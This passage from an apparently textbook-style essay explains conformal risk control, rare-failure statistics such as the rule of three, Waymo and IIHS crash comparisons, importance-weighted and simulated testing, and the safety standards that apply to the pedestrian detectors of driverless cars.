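With 99 calibration examples and an α of 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. The new example's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the returned set contains the correct class with at least 90 per cent probability. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, because the returned set then contains many classes.

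The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration examples and the new one is equally probable. This is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, because exchangeable examples need not be independent. Cards drawn from a shuffled pack, for example, are exchangeable even though drawing an ace makes another ace less likely. Driving data often violate even this condition. If the calibration images come from dry days and it has just started to rain, the next hundred images will all differ from them in the same way.

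Conformal risk control extends the method to other losses, including the share of objects that a detector misses in an image. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, applied it to a finished YOLOv8 detector. For each confidence threshold τ, they computed the average share of missed objects in n calibration images, R̂(τ). They then chose the highest threshold that satisfied

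(n × R̂(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 treats the new image as if the detector missed everything in it. Since the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss is at most α. With 99 images and a limit of 20 per cent, the detector may miss at most 19.2 per cent on average across the calibration images.

Changing the confidence threshold cannot recover objects if the detector produces no box for them. Even at a threshold of 0.001, between 11 and 18 per cent of the objects had no matching box, so this detector could not meet a limit of 10 per cent on missed objects, let alone 1 per cent.

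In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) set the confidence threshold first and then calibrate the boxes and the sets of possible classes. When Taylor and colleagues reproduced this method with a total error limit of 10 per cent, the measured error was between 8.3 and 10.0 per cent. However, in three of the four versions they ran, the sets contained on average 38 to 67 of the 80 classes, which would be of little use to a car's planner.

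### The guarantee is an average

The conformal guarantee, like the risk minimised in training, is an average over all cases. If people in wheelchairs make up 2 per cent of pedestrians, overall coverage can be 99 per cent even when coverage is 80 per cent for them and 99.4 per cent for everyone else.

Taylor and colleagues found such differences between weather conditions. With a limit of 20 per cent, a single threshold for all weather missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent at night.

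The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group separately. This brought the misses back within the limit in fog and at night, but the night thresholds produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The car must also identify which group applies, and the researchers' attempts to recognise fog from camera images failed. Small groups weaken the guarantee. With only 20 calibration images of wheelchair users, the formula can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/21 (4.8 per cent), even if the detector finds everyone in those images.

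Taylor and colleagues also describe methods by other researchers for groups and for shifted data. Blot and colleagues adjust the threshold to each input, which can control the risk within every group at once. In medical images of polyps, this kept recall at its target of 90 per cent and raised precision from 40 to 46 per cent. The method still requires exchangeable data. For shifted data, Farinhas and colleagues give less weight to calibration examples that seem unlike the current data. In simulated data with sudden changes, this reduced the miss rate from 24.6 to 19.6 per cent, just under the 20 per cent limit. The bound includes an extra term for how much the distributions differ. Nobody knows that difference for a street the car has yet to enter, so choosing the weights requires judgement.

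### What the car does after rejecting an input

A car that often rejected its inputs would be unusable. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar images raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. If one image in 100,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those, about one alarm in 5,600 is correct. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but both false alarms and misses are correlated across consecutive frames.

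Many unfamiliar images do not need to be rejected. A detector should still recognise pedestrians in light rain, even if its training data contained no rain. Li and colleagues found that this aim can conflict with rejecting outliers. When they trained a network to be unsure about outliers, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 per cent.

A fuse works because cutting the current is safe, but a moving car has no equally safe action. Stopping on a highway may cause a rear-end collision, and a person who takes over needs time to understand the situation. In Tempe, the operator was not even watching the road. Pulling over also requires perception, and the Waymo car in the Phoenix alley hit the pole while pulling over.

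Slowing down is often the better first response. Reducing the speed from 50 to 30 km/h, for example, shortens the stopping distance from about 18 metres to 7.5. It also gives the detector more images before the car reaches an obstacle, and a false alarm delays the car by only a few seconds. But the car can respond this way only if something raises an alarm, and an object that the detector misses may not raise one.

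### A second sensor

A different kind of sensor may detect what a camera misses. Abrecht and colleagues mention sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as a possible safeguard against errors by individual networks. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians independently, they both miss only one pedestrian in 10,000.

Their errors may coincide, though. Heavy rain affects both sensors, and a parked van can hide a child from both. If the two networks learned from the same drives, their training data may also lack the same kinds of pedestrian. Suppose half of each sensor's misses have a cause that always makes the other sensor miss the pedestrian too. Then neither sensor detects about 0.5 per cent of pedestrians, 50 times as many as if their errors were independent.

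## How much testing would show that a perception system is safe enough?

A second sensor or a runtime monitor makes dangerous misses rarer, but developers have to measure by how much. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they have to estimate the failure rate from a limited number of tests. When failures are as rare as deaths on the road, this takes an enormous amount of driving.

### A run without failures

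Suppose that each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent, since any higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

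p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft may fail in at most 2 out of 10,000 operations, so showing that it meets this limit would take about 15,000 operations without a failure. The bound rises to 4.7/n after one failure and 7.8/n after three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to automated cars, with each mile as a trial. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars kill people at no higher a rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

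The benchmark has hardly changed since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which implies 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which implies 303 million miles, though a single quarter is not comparable with a whole year. In 1994 the rate was 1.73, so the benchmark can change considerably over the life of a technology.

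Human drivers would cause about three deaths over any of these distances, because the required mileage is always three divided by their fatality rate. If the automated car is only as safe as they are, it will probably fail the test, and on average three people will die during it.

A clean run is also the easiest case. To show that a fleet is better than human drivers by a given margin, the difference between the two rates has to stand out from chance variation. Over n miles, an observed rate has a standard error of about √(λ/n), where λ is the fleet's true rate. For a test with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, the difference must be about 2.49 standard errors, so

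n = λ × (2.49 / (λ_human − λ))²

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles of test driving to show the difference in deaths, and 161 million miles to show it in reported injuries. If the fleet were only 5 per cent safer, the figure for deaths would be 215 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test driving before releasing them.

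### What driverless fleets have recorded

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's simplest case. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. In its public safety data, Waymo compares its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

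| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The totals for injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. For injuries of any kind, the numbers are far too large for chance to explain the gap. Even with only three serious crashes, the data put the reduction between about 85 and 99 per cent, if the human benchmark is right. The data are enough to show a reduction only because it is so large. If Waymo's cars had been 20 per cent safer than human drivers, showing a reduction in serious injuries would have taken about 590 million miles.

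The count of three also depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't obtain the report. If three of the unknown cases were also serious crashes, the difference would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

The data can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo includes deaths in the last row but doesn't report them separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistical comparison. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Even with no deaths, the cars would only just reach the 95 per cent threshold, and a single death would raise the upper bound on their death rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads.

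Inferring Waymo's death rate from its injury rate is risky, because the ratio of deaths to injuries may not be the same as for human drivers. The ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes evidently differs. The benchmarks imply that human drivers have one serious crash for every 18 crashes with an injury. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but they included three.

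### How much depends on the comparison group

Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The benchmark for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore larger in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Phoenix (71 per cent) mainly because the human benchmark is higher there.

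Waymo adjusts the human crash rate in two ways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often the busier ones. It also raises the rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this second adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from national data and may not be accurate for each city.

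An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, companies had to report even minor scrapes until a rule change in 2025, whereas people seldom report them. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. This left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

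The 68 per cent difference depends on those judgements, but different judgements could not easily eliminate it. The researchers would have had to classify about 200 crashes as reportable, more than three times as many as they did, for Waymo's rate to equal the human one. By city, Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, based on a small sample. The San Francisco figure is much less favourable than Waymo's own, but the two are compatible because IIHS also counted damage-only crashes and covered an earlier period. The gap between them shows how much a headline percentage can change with the definition of a crash and the choice of benchmark.

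Newer cars have better safety equipment, which could account for some of Waymo's advantage, as in Koopman and Widen's example of a risk subsidy. Insurance claims allow a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent lower than for recent models with modern driver assistance. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference in claims.

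The same comparison can't be made for other companies because, according to IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. But the mix can be misleading, because a type of crash can make up a larger share even when it happens less often per mile. Rear-end crashes make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and 17 per cent of the human benchmark, yet Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as human drivers. Their share is high because Waymo's rates for other types of crash are even further below the human rates.

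### Freeways, snow and new software

The rule of three and the confidence intervals assume that future trials resemble past ones. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with hardly any snow, and pools all software versions since driverless service began. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, the total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the mileage comes from the following six months. If an update introduced a new weakness, the older miles would dilute the evidence of it. If developers restarted the count with each version, they could never collect enough miles on any one version to compare deaths.

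The figures can miss problems on freeways. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the events on Highway 101 caused no collision or injury, and it restricted its freeway driving elsewhere while it evaluated its performance. These incidents don't affect the comparison for surface streets, but nobody could have predicted them from it.

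### From the whole car to the detector

Even a conclusive crash rate would not show how good a car's perception is. The rate depends on the sensors, the networks, the maps, the planner and the remote staff who assist Waymo cars in uncertain situations, as well as on other road users. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, found that driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash, so only some of the crashes can provide evidence about the detector. Most of the detector's misses never appear in the crash record, because the pedestrian steps back or the tracker fills in the missing detections.

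A carmaker could replace a good detector with a worse one, improve the planner at the same time, and see no change in the crash rate. If the cars then moved to a city with more pedestrians, the weaker detector might matter much more.

The record contains some indirect evidence about false detections. If they often made the cars brake needlessly, we would expect other drivers to hit the cars from behind more often. Smart Cities Dive, citing the IIHS study, reports that the cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human drivers were. Needless braking may still cause some of these crashes, but not enough to outweigh whatever else prevents them. The record includes only seven injured pedestrians, too few to show whether people in small groups, such as wheelchair users, face a higher risk than others.

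Testing the detector on its own requires a threshold for its error rate. Si, Krini and colleagues (2022), in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, propose a score for pedestrian detection that combines precision, recall and the overlap between predicted and actual boxes. It is calculated separately for different distance ranges, and they suggest 10 to 20 and 30 to 50 metres, based on city braking distances. Recall should count most because it affects whether pedestrians are hit, while precision mainly affects the passengers' comfort. They leave the exact weights and the minimum score to future standards.

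Their example of how to improve the score shows how easily the independence assumption slips in. They treat a detector's average precision of 90.2 per cent as its chance of finding a pedestrian in one frame. If the system accepts a pedestrian found in at least two of three frames, the chance rises to

0.902³ + 3 × 0.902² × 0.098 ≈ 97.3 per cent

This holds only if the frames are independent, as the paper states. If the detector misses the same person in all three frames, voting does not help and the figure stays at 90.2 per cent. The starting figure is itself doubtful, because average precision is an area under a curve, not a probability of detection.

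### Testing dangerous situations more often

Since most driving is uneventful, developers can save miles by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If g(s) is how often a situation s occurs on the road and q(s) how often it occurs in the test, the estimated failure rate on the road is

(1/n) × Σ [g(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ)] × Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise. This is importance weighting again, applied to testing instead of training.

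Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one scene out of 100,000, and the detector misses 1 per cent of these people. In ordinary recordings, such a miss occurs once in 10 million scenes. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 96 failures to estimate a rate to within 20 per cent, so the team would need 960 million scenes. If every test scene contains such a pedestrian, 9,600 scenes are enough. The team then weights each failure by 1/100,000 to estimate the rate of these misses in ordinary scenes.

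The saving depends on the figure of one in 100,000 being right. If pedestrians step out from behind vans in one scene out of 20,000, the estimated risk is five times too low, and further tests won't correct it. The people and vans in the tests must also resemble those on the road, which is doubtful for a dummy on a cart. The method therefore still relies on the assumption about the distribution, both for the frequency of each situation and for the variety within it. A situation that the team never includes has a q of zero, and nothing in the formula shows that it is missing.

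As in training, unequal weights also make the estimate less certain. If a team mostly tests the dangers it expects and the detector fails in a different situation, the result may be very uncertain, because one failure in a situation that is 100 times rarer in the tests than on the road counts as 100 failures.

### Simulation and reconstructed crashes

Testing in simulation costs less per mile than testing on roads. *TeraSim* (2025) generates realistic traffic with occasional dangerous behaviour, so that testers can estimate a crash rate for driving software instead of only checking whether it passes a list of scenarios. In about 6,000 test runs, the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 0.00416 times per mile, or about once every 240 miles. That is more than 2,000 times the human rate the researchers used for comparison.

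The planner received the true positions of all objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the test's crash rate measures planning without perception. A driverless fleet's crash rate includes the effects of perception but can't separate them from those of planning. To test the detector in the same way, the simulator would also have to produce camera images, and synthetic images differ from real ones in ways that can affect a network. The simulated crash rate predicts the rate on real roads only if simulated road users behave dangerously as often as real ones, and in the same ways. Someone has to estimate those frequencies from recorded traffic, where the worst behaviour is rare.

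Developers can also simulate crashes that have already happened, which provides evidence about deaths without waiting for new ones. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

But the sample consists of situations in which people failed. It can show that the software avoids human mistakes, such as speeding or drunk driving, but not whether the software fails in situations that people handle easily, because those produced no fatal crashes to reconstruct. For example, three human drivers in a row would rarely enter a closed construction zone. Inferring an overall death rate from such a study requires assuming that driverless cars don't add new kinds of fatal crash.

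### Test sets that are deliberately not i.i.d.

A random sample is the right way to estimate an average, but it is inefficient for other questions. Abrecht and colleagues point out that i.i.d. sampling is not always suitable, for example when testers want to know how one factor affects a network. A random sample also contains few members of rare groups, such as wheelchair users, so a team testing whether the detector finds them can record 300 wheelchair users instead of relying on a random sample.

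A test of a pedestrian detector could cover 20 groups, defined by distance, lighting, clothing or the use of a wheelchair. If the detector finds all 300 people in one group, its miss rate there is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. By the union bound, making this claim for all 20 groups at once with the same confidence requires about 600 people in each group, or 12,000 in total, again with no misses. The result is far more informative about safety than one error rate for 12,000 random pedestrians, because that rate can be low even if the detector misses many people in a small group.

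A test that samples each group separately does not by itself show how often the detector fails on the road. For that, the team also needs to know how common each group is in traffic and how severe a miss would be. The test still assumes that the data within each group are i.i.d. Three hundred wheelchair users filmed in one city on sunny days may not represent those in another city in the rain, and 300 frames of the same ten people are certainly not 300 independent trials.

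If the team retrains the network after finding a weakness, it also needs new people for the next test.

### What standards and laws require

An acceptable miss rate depends on the rest of the vehicle and on where it drives, so no standard could turn these calculations into a single pass mark for all perception systems. The main standards instead regulate how developers find risks and justify their decisions.

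ISO 21448 traces harm from a triggering condition to the behaviour of the vehicle. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. As Abrecht and colleagues summarise it, developers must validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. During operation, they must monitor vehicles to check their estimates and identify new risks as the world changes. Both requirements go well beyond a low average error on a test set, though what counts as acceptable risk remains a matter of judgement.

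A team can estimate how often its system will meet kinds of situation that are missing from its data. Suppose the team sorts 100,000 independent scenes into kinds of situation, and 50 of the kinds appear only once. If we remove one scene at random, its kind is missing from the rest in 50 cases out of 100,000. The chance that the next scene will be of a new kind is therefore about 1 in 2,000. This is the Good–Turing estimate. It requires i.i.d. scenes, it depends on how finely people divide situations into kinds, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

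ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It treats datasets as engineering products with their own life cycle, from the safety requirements they must meet to their maintenance after release. It also requires developers to argue, with evidence, that the AI system is safe enough for its role. It sets no general limit on the error rate of a pedestrian detector.

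The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Under this guidance, applicants should define the operating conditions of the machine learning component itself, show that their data cover these conditions completely and representatively, and provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation. A bound from an independent test set could qualify, but bounds based on the number of parameters in a network would be useless for this purpose.

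Aviation has numerical targets for whole systems. On large airliners, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers therefore combine evidence about separate components, and must judge how much of the permitted risk a network may account for.

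The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. The Act sets no numerical standard for "sufficiently representative".

These duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, because both have their own EU approval rules. But the European Commission must take these duties into account when it adds rules on AI to vehicle and aviation law. As adopted in 2024, the Act was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

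### Road statistics or a safety case first?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the pedestrian detector, the main claim might be that it creates no unreasonable risk on city streets in daylight. The supporting claims could be that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 people in the car's path, that the test streets resemble those in service, and that the car slows down when the camera is dirty. Each claim needs its own evidence, and critics can challenge each one separately. The average error on a test set supports only a small part of the argument.

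Some people would rather rely on results on the road. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road safety offices, said in response to the IIHS study that these technologies should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles". He contrasted such data with overreactions to a single video or isolated incident. Crash rates are useful because they don't depend on whether engineers thought of every danger. They include the unknown scenarios in proportion to how often those occur on the roads where the fleet drives.

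In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra and Groves found that deploying the cars early could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That conclusion assumes we can tell when the cars have become better than human drivers, but Kalra and Paddock found it impractical to show before deployment that they cause fewer deaths.

The case for making a safety argument before deployment is that crash statistics for a driverless fleet exist only after the public has shared the road with it. Waymo takes this position. It uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and describes its crash data as a check afterwards. It explicitly denies that a statistically significant reduction in crashes establishes that its cars are "safe enough".

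Safety cases also have a serious weakness. Developers write them about their own products, usually without publishing the evidence, and a persuasive argument can still omit the danger that matters. Hansson's objection to relying on calculated probabilities applies here too, since developers can't easily allow for mistakes in their own arguments. Waymo's approval process presumably covered the software that later drove cars into the construction zones, but it evidently did not prevent those events. The company's crash comparison excluded the roads where they occurred.

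The DMV acted on a recurring fault that had not yet hurt anyone on Highway 101, which neither approach captures well. Three cars entering the same closure count as little more than one event when estimating a rate, because they run the same software and met the same signs. But the repetition strengthens the evidence of a fault, since it shows that the error was not a fluke. Adkins's warning about isolated incidents is sound when people use them to estimate how dangerous a fleet is, but less convincing when an incident reveals a cause that every car in the fleet shares.

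Regulators can also use the two kinds of evidence in turn. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, and regulations that change as knowledge grows. By Waymo's benchmarks, a new fleet would need to drive about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show that its rate of such crashes is no higher than that of human drivers, and about 14 million miles without a serious injury crash to show the same for those. A regulator could require a safety case before the first of those miles and allow the fleet to grow as it passes each mark. The mark for deaths would still be about 270 million miles away, so the decision to let the fleet grow that large would have to rest mainly on the safety case.
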